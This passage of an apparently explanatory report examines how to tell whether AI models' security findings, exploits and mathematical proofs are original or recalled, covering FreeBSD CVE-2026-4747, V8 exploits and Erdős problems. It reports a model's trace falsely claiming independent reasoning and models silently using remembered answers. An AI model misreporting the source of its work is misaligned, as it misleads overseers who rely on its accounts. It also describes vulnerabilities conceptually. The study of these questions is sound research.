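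Copies are a problem here too, as with flaw C in the invented example at the beginning, because each copy's estimated influence will be close to zero. The developer would have to find all the copies and add up their influence.

### Comparing models with and without the source

Removing the source and retraining the model gives the most direct answer, but this is too expensive for a large model, as the attempts described at the beginning showed. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues used a cheaper substitute, comparing a saved earlier version of a model with a later version trained on the code in question. They did this for four open models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters, far more than the models in the retraining experiments.

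The goal was to find functions whose logic the later model had memorized but expressed in different code. The earlier and later models each got a function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, then wrote the rest. A coding agent ran the original function and both models' versions on about ten inputs and compared their behavior. The function counted as memorized if the later model's version matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs and the earlier model's version didn't. To exclude ordinary copies, the later model's text also had to differ substantially from the original.

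Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met these conditions, depending on the model and the language. A search for similar text would have missed more than 90% of the functions whose behavior the later model reproduced and the earlier one didn't. The 32-billion-parameter model memorized 20% to 70% more than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues chose functions with distinctive logic, such as fixed business rules, so the rates don't apply to code in general.

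The later version had also trained on much other material, so part of the difference may reflect better programming. This matters less for arbitrary rules, which a model can't work out however good it is, than it would for a security flaw, where a better programmer is more likely to notice a missing length check. Time is another limit, since running the functions took two to five minutes each on average, depending on the language.

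Researchers can also add the answers instead of removing them. Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026) did this with vulnerability records in *BenchGuard* and found that overlap between training and test data raised scores. The gain disappeared on records that didn't overlap, which suggests that the models had learned those particular answers rather than a better way to classify flaws. Adding records to a small model takes much less computation than removing them from a large one, but it doesn't show how memorization affected a particular commercial model.

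Unlearning, discussed earlier as a way to test whether a model can rederive a result, would avoid retraining. Like influence functions, it has difficulty with copies, because it has to remove every version of the answer from the model.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *reasoning trace* may reveal a solution's source. GPT-5.2, for example, recalled in its trace the Django version that had introduced a parameter. Developers of leading models often show users only a summary, so the full trace may be available only to the developers.

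Testers usually have another model read the traces because there are too many for people to read. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for memorized source code. Evidence counted as clear only if an agent had accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. Standard programming choices and anything in the papers supplied with the task didn't count. The researchers also measured how much of the agent's code matched the original in runs of at least 25 tokens. They regard the two checks together as a rough indication of memorization, not proof.

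The order of the edits can be better evidence of recall than the final patch. Endor Labs classed 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed cases as "recall-then-diverge", meaning the model recalled the structure of the real fix but implemented it differently. Comparing only the finished patches could miss these cases. The auditors look at how early and how suddenly the code starts to resemble the real fix.

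A trace can also support a claim of independent work. In one task from Home Assistant, which is home automation software, anyone on the network could read the error log without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves files, wrote that "static paths bypass the view auth check", and made its first edit 15 steps later. Its solution used the same design as the real fix but different code. The trace shows a plausible route from the code to the answer, which a correct patch alone can't show. But the flaw has been public since 2018, so the model's training may have guided where it looked.

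A model's own account of its reasoning isn't reliable. After reading the installed copy of Mako, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". Compagna found no earlier draft or idea in the transcript for it to confirm. If the auditors had read only Claude's statement, they might have counted the patch as the model's own work.

A model's failure to mention a source is even weaker evidence, because it can use a remembered answer without saying so. In Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026), the audit flagged 16 of GPT-6 Astra's patches, and the inspecting model cleared all of them. Codex's restrictions make it unlikely that GPT-6 Astra looked those patches up, but they don't prevent recall. If a model remembered a fix but wrote it in its own style, an inspector would find little sign of the source. The same limit applies to research problems,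 where Google DeepMind has read its agent's logs for signs of a source.

Memory may also affect only where the model looks. Suppose a model opens the image program and goes straight to read_caption because it vaguely remembers a bug there. It then reads the function, notices the missing check and explains the flaw correctly. Every step in the trace is sound, and the choice of function, the only part that came from memory, looks like luck. A tester could detect this only over many tasks, by checking whether the model finds the right function sooner for old flaws than for equally difficult new ones.

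## Does finding an unknown vulnerability prove that the model did not remember it?

Any success on a known flaw may have come from memory, so testers could use only flaws that nobody has reported. Anthropic did this when it introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The argument of Carlini and colleagues has three steps:

- A model may succeed on known flaws because it remembers them, as the walkthroughs that Mythos Preview cited for CVE-2024-1086 suggest.
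- A zero-day can't have appeared in the training data, because nobody knew that it existed.
- A model that finds a zero-day therefore isn't remembering it, and the discovery "must be genuine".

Even if no document in the training data describes a vulnerability, one may describe the same mistake in another program, perhaps in a copy of the same code. A model that has read that document may find the new bug by recognizing the old one.

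It is also hard to show that nobody knew about the flaw, since someone may have described it on a forum that the software's maintainers never read.

One of the flaws in Anthropic's announcement, CVE-2026-4747 in the FreeBSD operating system, turned out to have a published relative almost two decades old.

### A flaw that MIT fixed in 2007

FreeBSD's file server lets other computers read and write files over a network. When a signed request arrives, the server rebuilds part of it in a 128-byte block of memory to check the signature. Fixed fields take up 32 bytes, which leaves 96 for the sender's credential. The server accepts credentials of up to 400 bytes, so copying one into the block can write up to 304 bytes past its end. The flaw affects only servers that have loaded an optional security module. FreeBSD (2026) announced the fix on March 26 and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude,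 Anthropic".

MIT (2007) had published an advisory on the same mistake in Kerberos, its network login system.

| | MIT Kerberos, CVE-2007-3999 | FreeBSD, CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | svcauth_gss_validate | svc_rpc_gss_validate |
| Block of memory | rpchdr, 128 bytes | rpchdr, 128 bytes |
| Longest credential accepted | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Does the sender have to log in first? | No | No |
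| Fix announced | September 4, 2007 | March 26, 2026 |

The two functions have a common ancestor. FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c*, which contains the flaw, has a University of Michigan copyright notice from 2000 and lists revision 1.27 of an older file, dated January 2002. MIT's file has the same notice and lists revision 1.28 of that file, dated October 2002. The programmer's comment above the faulty code is also the same in both files, apart from one marker. The mistake almost certainly comes from the Michigan original.

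FreeBSD took the code from Michigan, so MIT's fix never reached it. In FreeBSD's *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC*, the developer names "an old implementation from the University of Michigan" as the starting point. Rabson (2008), in *svn commit*, then added this kind of authentication to the kernel on November 3, 2008, fourteen months after MIT's announcement. In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026), who fixed the flaw that year, traced it to Rabson's change.

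CVE-2026-4747 is therefore a variant, like the invented bug in the image program. It was also a zero-day, because FreeBSD's maintainers didn't know about it. But MIT's advisory, patch and corrected code had been public for more than 18 years. Outsiders can't confirm that Mythos Preview was trained on any of them, but it would be surprising if it wasn't.

The model might even have had the fix in its workspace and been able to read it offline, because FreeBSD's source code includes a corrected copy of MIT's file, *svc_auth_gss.c*. The change history in FreeBSD's *librpcsec_gss* shows that the project was already switching a related library to MIT's version in August 2025. The model still seems unlikely to have looked up the fix, because Carlini and colleagues describe a search of kernel files and the corrected copy is elsewhere in the source tree. A transcript would show whether the model opened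 that copy.

### Was it retrieval?

The security blog flyingpenguin made the bluntest case against Anthropic. Its *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) describes the shared ancestry, states that the training data contains the 2007 fix, and concludes that the discovery was "just retrieval".

The evidence is not strong enough to support that conclusion. The model had probably read about the 2007 flaw, but it may not have needed that knowledge. Models found the invented flaw B almost as often without the writeup as with it.

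Anthropic's public record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, includes the full text of the report that Carlini sent to FreeBSD. Carlini explains that he used a language model to find the bug but checked it and wrote the email himself. He doesn't mention Kerberos or the 2007 flaw. He worries that he has missed something, because so simple a bug "feels like something that would have been caught". The security company Tenable had already caught it in MIT's copy of the code.

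Carlini apparently didn't know about the connection, so the model probably hadn't pointed it out. This is only weak evidence against recall, since models often use remembered answers without saying so. The fixes also differ, since Carlini suggested making the block of memory larger, whereas MIT rejected credentials that didn't fit. But Carlini may have thought of his fix himself, in which case the difference isn't evidence about what the model remembered.

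Carlini also replied to flyingpenguin by email. According to flyingpenguin, he said that he had run his existing setup for finding Linux bugs on FreeBSD instead. Mythos Preview found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then gave the flaw to the model in a second setup built for writing exploits. He pointed out that Anthropic's announcement discusses the flaw in its section on exploitation, and said that the exploit was the achievement being presented.

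The announcement puts the flaw in that section, but it also says that Mythos Preview "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" the flaw. It uses the case to argue that models can check files that people assume someone has already checked. Readers could reasonably take this as a claim about discovery too.

Carlini's reply shifts the discussion from the vulnerability to the exploit, which does have a better claim to originality. MIT had received a proof of concept in 2007 but believed that it wasn't circulating publicly. An attack on the Kerberos program would also have needed substantial changes to work against FreeBSD's kernel, where the memory layout and defenses are different. The exploit was new work, but the model relied on standard techniques to write it, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

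Whether other models could have written the exploit is a separate question. Three days after FreeBSD announced the flaw, the research company Calif.io had two working exploits, which Claude Opus 4.6 produced in about four hours. But the flaw was already public, and Carlini and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance.

### How hard was the flaw to find?

A model hardly needs to remember a flaw that is easy to see. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested this soon after the announcement. AISLE has its own AI system for finding flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that Anthropic's model isn't essential.

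In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed the faulty function to eight small, cheap models, and all eight found the overflow, including one that activates only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. One of the eight, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is not open-weight, meaning that it isn't available for anyone to download, although flyingpenguin calls all eight open-weight.

The models had a lot of help. They saw one function of a few dozen lines, taken from a 1,653-line file in FreeBSD's kernel source, which has roughly 35,000 files. Fort also told them that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length of the credential comes from the incoming message. They only had to notice that the code didn't check this length against the space available.

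After a reader found that one model also reported a flaw in the corrected function, Fort tested both versions three times each. These are the results for the six models with complete runs:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Recognized the patched version as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
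| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models' most common argument was that a negative length would get past the new check, which is impossible because the program stores the length as a number that can't be negative. Only GPT-OSS-120b clearly distinguished between the two versions. The three models at the bottom of the table may have scored eight out of eight largely because they readily call the function vulnerable.

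Fort suggests that the models raised false alarms because the prompt encouraged them to find something. A vague memory that this function was once vulnerable would also produce them. A clear memory of MIT's fix probably wouldn't, because FreeBSD's fix also adds a length check, which a model that remembered MIT's fix should have recognized.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested larger models with less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight attempts per model on the whole file and eight on the function alone. An attempt counts in this table if the model's main finding was the right function:

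| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The figures for the function alone are less impressive than they look, since there was only one function to name. Gemini named it without explaining how the flaw worked. On the whole file, Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven attempts, but only after reporting a different bug. DeepSeek R1 never found the flaw in the whole file, and Semgrep's text and tables give different results for DeepSeek R1 on the function alone.

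Semgrep's test is some evidence against simple retrieval. All of these models came out long after 2007 and had probably been trained on descriptions of MIT's flaw, yet they usually missed FreeBSD's version of it in a single file. Training on a similar published flaw was not enough by itself for them to find this one reliably. Mythos Preview may have succeeded because it remembers more than the other models or because it reasons better about code.

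How testers set up the search also makes a large difference. *System Over Model* used a program that first has a model summarize each file, noting where outside data enters and which blocks of memory have a fixed size. The program then has a model look for bugs, with examples of common types, and runs several rounds of review to weed out mistakes. Given the whole file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly passed the patched version in 17 of 18. GPT-5.4 found the flaw all three times, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test, where the prompt was little more than a request to find the vulnerability. Fort's instructions point the model toward exactly this type of bug without mentioning the FreeBSD bug itself.

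In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar then ran Fort's program with the model Gemma 4 31B on about 50 files from the same part of the kernel. Gemma reported 157 possible bugs and kept 30 after review. Only one of the 30 was real, and it wasn't CVE-2026-4747. Gemma had dismissed that overflow on the basis of a length check that wasn't in the code. In 17 repeat scans of the faulty file, it found the flaw every time. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a model can't find a flaw, and a success is hard to interpret without knowing how many false reports came with it.

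Anthropic's setup helped Mythos Preview find the right file among the hundreds of kernel files it searched. The setup assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those rated most likely to contain serious bugs. Files that process data from the internet or handle user authentication got the top rating. This file does both, so it would have ranked near the top even if the model's training data had never mentioned MIT's flaw.

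The model seems more likely to have worked out the overflow from the code than to have needed the 2007 flaw. The mistake is simple once somebody reads the function, and Anthropic's setup made sure that the model read it. But the public evidence can't rule out transfer from the 2007 flaw.

### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test would be to retrain the model on data with no trace of the 2007 flaw, but this would be far too expensive. A memory probe would be cheap, but it could show only that the model remembers the flaw, not that it used this memory to find the FreeBSD vulnerability.

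Disguising the code would get closer to an answer. The tester would rewrite the FreeBSD function so that it behaves in the same way but no longer resembles the Michigan original in its names, comments or layout. As a control for added difficulty, the tester would do the same with a newly invented overflow that is about as hard to find and has no published relative. Each version of the file would contain only one of the two flaws. Here are invented results from 400 runs on each version:

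| Invented results | Familiar code | Rewritten code | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD flaw | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| New flaw with no published relative | 30% | 27% | 3 points |

Suppose rewriting the code lowers the success rate by 15 points more on the FreeBSD flaw than in the comparison case, with a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points. That would suggest that the model often recognized the old code. If both rates fell by about 3 points, recognizing the code would explain little of the model's success. The model could still remember the general idea of the 2007 flaw, because rewriting the code doesn't remove that idea.

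The test needs a model whose training ended before FreeBSD's announcement, because a later model's training data may include CVE-2026-4747 itself. Mythos Preview qualifies, since Anthropic reported the flaw a week before the announcement. Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. At that rate, 1,600 similar runs would cost up to about $32,000.

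The result would apply only to this flaw. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and some of the others may be variants too. For example, Fort's scan of FreeBSD found a bug in the same authentication code, and a fix for that bug had existed since 2017. As Anthropic's reports become public, clone detection could show how many of the flaws are variants of ones that somebody had already fixed. The model's success rate on flaws that are not such variants would measure discovery better than the total number of flaws it found.

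### Flaws with no known relative

The OpenBSD flaw is better evidence of independent work, partly because it is harder to find. The model had to connect three parts: the missing check described earlier, the overflow it allows, and a write through a null pointer. In Semgrep's whole-file test, only one of 40 attempts gave the right function as its main finding, and that attempt explained two of the three parts. Even when shown only that function, Opus 4.6 found all three parts in just one of eight attempts. In Fort's test, GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, but Fort warns that the prompts sometimes included hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound.

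Carlini and colleagues don't describe searching for the same mistake in other systems. The obvious place to look is network code that shares ancestry with OpenBSD's, especially if somebody has since added the missing check. Network programmers already know that these comparisons fail when two numbers are too far apart. Knowing this would help a model about as much as knowing that strcat is risky helped with OpenSC. The model would still have to work out how the failure combines with the missing check.

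The third flaw is in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It marks parts that belong to no slice with the number 65,535, which is safe only if no frame has that many slices. If a frame does, the decoder can treat one of these parts as belonging to the current slice and write outside the table's memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2010 made it a vulnerability.

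Programmers have long known that a special marker can collide with a real value. If another project copied the decoder and later fixed the flaw, that fix could be a more specific source. The FreeBSD flaw also looked like one everybody had missed until somebody compared the code with MIT's, so it is worth checking for such a fix.

*CyberGym* provides a larger group of new flaws. Wang and colleagues report 34 zero-days, which their agents found in two ways. In the benchmark's main task, some of the inputs that agents wrote to trigger the flaw described to them also crashed the newest version of the program, where that flaw no longer existed. This revealed ten unknown vulnerabilities. The researchers then let agents search 431 open-source projects without any description and found 25 more. (The two figures add up to 35, so the total of 34 presumably counts one flaw only once.)

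An agent that happens to find a different flaw clearly isn't reproducing a remembered solution to its assigned task. But the task description led it to a weak part of the program, and the new flaw may be closely related to the old one. The open-ended searches are better evidence of discovery because the agents had no such guidance. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had patched ten of the 34 flaws, and four had received CVE numbers.

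### How often do people find the same flaw?

People also independently find flaws that others have already found, so an earlier report doesn't show that a later finder knew about it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws. It estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used more than 4,300 reported flaws and estimated that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% within a year.

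The estimates differ largely because they use different kinds of data. RAND compared a secret collection with public disclosures, so it couldn't count outsiders who found a flaw but kept it secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports, mostly for popular software such as browsers and Android, where many people search the same code at the same time.

These rates also put the age of a flaw in perspective. If outsiders find a share *r* of flaws each year, the share still undiscovered after *t* years is:

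(1 − *r*)^*t*

At 5.7% a year, about 37% of flaws would stay hidden for 17 years, the age of the FreeBSD flaw, and about a fifth would stay hidden for 27 years, the age of OpenBSD's. At 15% a year, the figures would be 6% and 1%. The true shares are probably higher, because flaws that survive their first few years tend to be harder to find. Either way, a flaw can stay hidden for decades without being especially hard to find, perhaps because nobody looked closely at the file containing it.

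Linux's maintainers report that AI tools have made duplicates much more common. Nobody seems to have measured a newer rate to compare with the 2017 estimates, but Fort's experiments suggest why duplicates have increased. After GPT-5.4 nano found a previously unreported bug, about 26 years old, in FreeBSD's networking code, Fort gave the same file to five other models. Each found the bug in at least two of three runs. Copies of a single model overlap even more. Anthropic gave each copy of Mythos Preview a different file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times.

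### A new method for an old flaw

A model can also do original work on a publicly known flaw. After the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the vulnerable version and the official patch, so it only has to exploit the flaw, not find it. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control of the engine's process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for any of them with the same setup.

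All the flaws were public, and a model may have read exploits for some of them. The published exploits for one flaw, CVE-2023-6702, worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that used a different method and worked almost every time. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had privately discussed this method but "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Lee says no public information about the technique was available.

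This is unusually good evidence that the model worked something out. The two experts had discussed the method privately but hadn't published it, so their discussion resembles a sealed answer. The evidence still depends on Lee's knowledge of what was public, and somebody may have described a similar method for another flaw. Published exploits for CVE-2023-6702 may also have helped the model with the early steps.

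Carlini and colleagues made a more general argument about the exploits they published for two old Linux flaws. They accepted that Mythos Preview might have drawn on prior knowledge, but didn't believe it had, because its zero-day exploits were just as sophisticated. This is an informal version of a time split, and it would be more convincing with success rates for both known flaws and zero-days. Mythos Preview succeeded on more than half of the 40 known flaws it selected from a list of 100, but a handful of impressive zero-day exploits doesn't show how often it would succeed without published help.

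The new exploit for CVE-2023-6702 used a method that apparently wasn't public to attack a publicly known flaw in V8. Nobody had reported the FreeBSD flaw, but MIT had explained the same mistake in 2007. A tester who checks only whether the flaw was new would count the FreeBSD case as a discovery and might dismiss the V8 exploit as recall.

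## How is novelty judged when a model solves an open research problem?

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Looking up these solutions was useful, but the episode also showed that a problem listed as open may already have been solved. Several later claims of discovery relied on the same label.

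The mathematician Thomas Bloom began the database of Erdős problems in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine, he meant it for his own use and hoped that modern methods would solve the more obscure problems. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke count 685 open problems out of 1,105 on October 31, 2025. They explain that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one. Such a search can easily miss a solution because Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and scattered his problems across many sources. Mathematicians had wasted effort on some problems that were already solved.

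### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Google DeepMind then ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems still listed as open in December 2025 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia checked its own proofs in ordinary language, which left 212 answers for people to examine.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
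| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Correct, with no earlier solution found | 4 |

The other 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't meant, often a trivial one. This usually happened because a technical term had several valid definitions and nobody had given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site. For Erdős-75, the statement in the database matched Erdős's paper, but he had stated the problem wrongly there.

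Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 remaining answers into four categories:

| Category | What happened | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found the first known solution | 2 | Erdős-1051, about infinite sums |
| Partial AI solution | Aletheia found the first known answer to one part of a problem | 2 | Erdős-654, which asks several questions |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia wrote a solution, and people later found an older one | 4 | Erdős-397, which resembles an olympiad problem |
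| Literature identification | Aletheia found that somebody had already published the solution | 5 | Erdős-333, which people briefly credited to GPT-5.2 Pro |

The first two categories contain the four possible discoveries. The team's experts think none of them would be enough for a research paper, and some are at the level of a student exercise. Erdős-1051, in the first category, is the best case for original work. Earlier papers dealt with closely related problems without solving it, and the researchers don't think any particular human argument inspired Aletheia's solution, though it uses a classical idea. Mathematicians later extended the solution, with AI help, into a research paper. Erdős-652, the other problem in the first category, follows immediately from published results.

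### Why the number of discoveries kept falling

At one point, the researchers counted nine new solutions. When they first published the study, they counted five as new and eight as already in the literature. In the revised version of February 5, 2026, they counted four as new and nine as already in the literature. Every reduction in the number of new solutions came from questions about earlier work, not mathematical errors. Finding out whether a solution was already known, and whether it answered the right question, took longer than checking the mathematics.

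Some of the older solutions were almost impossible to find by searching for the problem. A 1981 paper answers Erdős-1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Erdős-707 decades before Erdős posed the conjecture, so his paper couldn't have mentioned it. AI played no part in finding that solution.

The answer to Erdős-397 was in a school competition. The problem concerns the numbers C(2*n*, *n*), which count the ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. Erdős asked whether only finitely many products of these numbers can be equal if no *n* appears twice. Here is one such coincidence:

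C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50)

There are infinitely many, because the following formula works for every whole number *a* from 2 upward, with *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1:

C(2*a*, *a*) × C(4*a* + 4, 2*a* + 2) × C(2*c*, *c*) = C(2*a* + 2, *a* + 1) × C(4*a*, 2*a*) × C(2*c* + 2, *c* + 1)

Aletheia found a simple counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, which a few lines of algebra confirm. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, later found the same one. People noticed only afterwards that the problem was nearly identical to Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

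A literature search therefore gives only an upper bound on the number of new results, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Failing to find an older solution doesn't prove that a result is new. Suppose a model solves 100 "open" problems, 70 of which have an older solution, and a search finds the older solution four times out of five. The search will identify 56 of the old results and leave 44 that look new, but 14 of those, nearly a third, are also old.

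The bound is tighter for a famous problem, because more people have been looking for a solution and would recognize one. Aletheia's problems were mostly obscure. The researchers find it plausible that people had solved even the four remaining problems years earlier and never published the solutions because they seemed unimportant. The model's results would still be discoveries in that case, since it couldn't have read unpublished solutions.

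### Subconscious plagiarism

For the four "independent rediscoveries", the researchers searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had taken the solution directly from the older publication, and found none. But they point out that the model could have absorbed the solution in training, or from a text that drew on the original. They call this risk *subconscious plagiarism*, in which a model reproduces published knowledge from its training without crediting the source.

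The log check is good evidence that a model didn't look up a solution but, like any reading of a reasoning trace, weak evidence that it didn't recall one. "Independent rediscovery" is therefore a stronger label than the evidence supports, and some of these four solutions may have been recalled. The check also requires a known source to compare with the logs. Nobody has found one for the four possible discoveries, so a reader of those logs wouldn't know which ideas to look for.

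Of the rediscoveries, Erdős-397 gives the most reason to suspect memorization. Olympiad problems and their solutions circulate widely online, and two different systems gave the same counterexample. However, the counterexample is simple enough that both systems could have found it by trying a few natural formulas. A memory probe would help distinguish these explanations. A tester could give the model the Chinese olympiad problem without its solution, ask for an immediate answer without any working, and compare the result with those on new problems of similar difficulty.

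Other solutions are cases of transfer, which reuse a known method without reproducing a known answer. Kevin Barreto, one of the study's authors, helped obtain GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to Erdős-205, 401, 728 and 729, and stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. The last three appear to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, who deserves part of the credit. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Erdős-728 as open but minor, and within reach of known methods. Erdős-281, by contrast, already had a solution, but the AI's proof is different and may be new.

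### Why a formal proof doesn't show novelty

Many AI-generated proofs are now written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the check succeeds, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. The result doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so a proof copied from the 1981 paper would pass just as a new one would.

Lean's library can't serve as a catalogue of earlier results, because mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into it. If it contained most published theorems, a program could search it for an equivalent statement, but the search would still miss theorems that imply the result less directly.

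A formal proof can also correctly answer the wrong question. Many of Aletheia's 50 misdirected answers would probably have passed a formal check if someone had formalized the misread problem along with the solution. An expert has to compare the formal statement with the problem the original author meant, and may also be the person most likely to recognize an older result.

### How often do AI-written papers copy ideas?

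Copying is easier to study in mathematics than in most fields, because two proofs of the same theorem are obviously related. In experimental research, a model can reword somebody else's method and present it as its own. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, 2025) measured how often this happens by asking 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled each of 50 research documents written by language models.

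The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper, with a method that matched it step by step, or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the original papers' authors. These documents didn't credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copied ideas. Most of the remaining documents also had some similarity to earlier work, and only a small fraction seemed completely new.

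With 12 cases out of 50, the 95% interval is about 14% to 37%. The true share could be higher still, since experts can report only sources they know or find. It could also be different for current models, because the documents came from older systems. The figure also doesn't show whether a model remembered the earlier paper or reached the same idea from the same background reading, as researchers in a crowded field often do.

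Telling reviewers to look for sources probably matters a great deal. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had more than 100 language processing researchers write or review proposals. Reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from a model rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of the human experts. Reviewers may rate an idea as new because they have never seen it, and having to look for its source gives them a reason to keep searching. First Proof's referees have adopted a similar approach in mathematics, scoring attribution separately from correctness.

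### Results that go beyond the literature

By mid-2026, models were solving problems that had attracted far more attention than most of Aletheia's. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes one of them, the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n* and is at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with more such pairs than this bound allows.

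On the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that confirms and explains the argument. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it for the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it. The case for novelty is much better here than for Erdős-397. Experts had worked on the problem for eighty years and believed the conjecture, so a published disproof would almost certainly have been noticed. The model used existing tools, class field towers, which number theorists had developed for other purposes, but apparently nobody had thought to apply them to this problem.

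Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős-1196, a conjecture about 60 years old. Nature reports that the strategy surprised specialists, unlike the strategies in other AI solutions. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* says no human had thought of the method and that experts believe it may have further uses. The specialists' surprise is evidence that nobody had used the method on this problem, but it is weaker evidence that nobody had used it anywhere, because a specialist in one field may not know what is routine in another.

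### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Aletheia produced few enough correct solutions that its team could investigate them one by one. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, released 722 of the model's manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Forty-two percent came with complete Lean proofs.

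Those Lean proofs show that the results are correct, but readers have to judge novelty from the papers and from what specialists know. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. For the others, outsiders can't check whether a prompt contained a useful hint or which papers influenced the solution. Mathematicians advising the company call the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

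Most of Aletheia's results were old, but that does not mean most of these are. Leech and colleagues report that the solved problems include 90 from a list, compiled with AI, of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Any one of those is very unlikely to have an earlier solution that nobody noticed. The risk of an unnoticed solution is greater for the other 282, some of which may have had few readers.

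In the best-known result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of constant width inside the region where they could lie. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. The theorem was clearly new, but the novelty of its method is harder to judge, because the paper proves a new sieve (a technique for filtering numbers) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

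Another paper deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians were stuck because they couldn't find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need one, which is good evidence that the approach was new. But the 62-page proof depends on two other papers from the same release, so anyone tracing its ideas has to trace theirs too.

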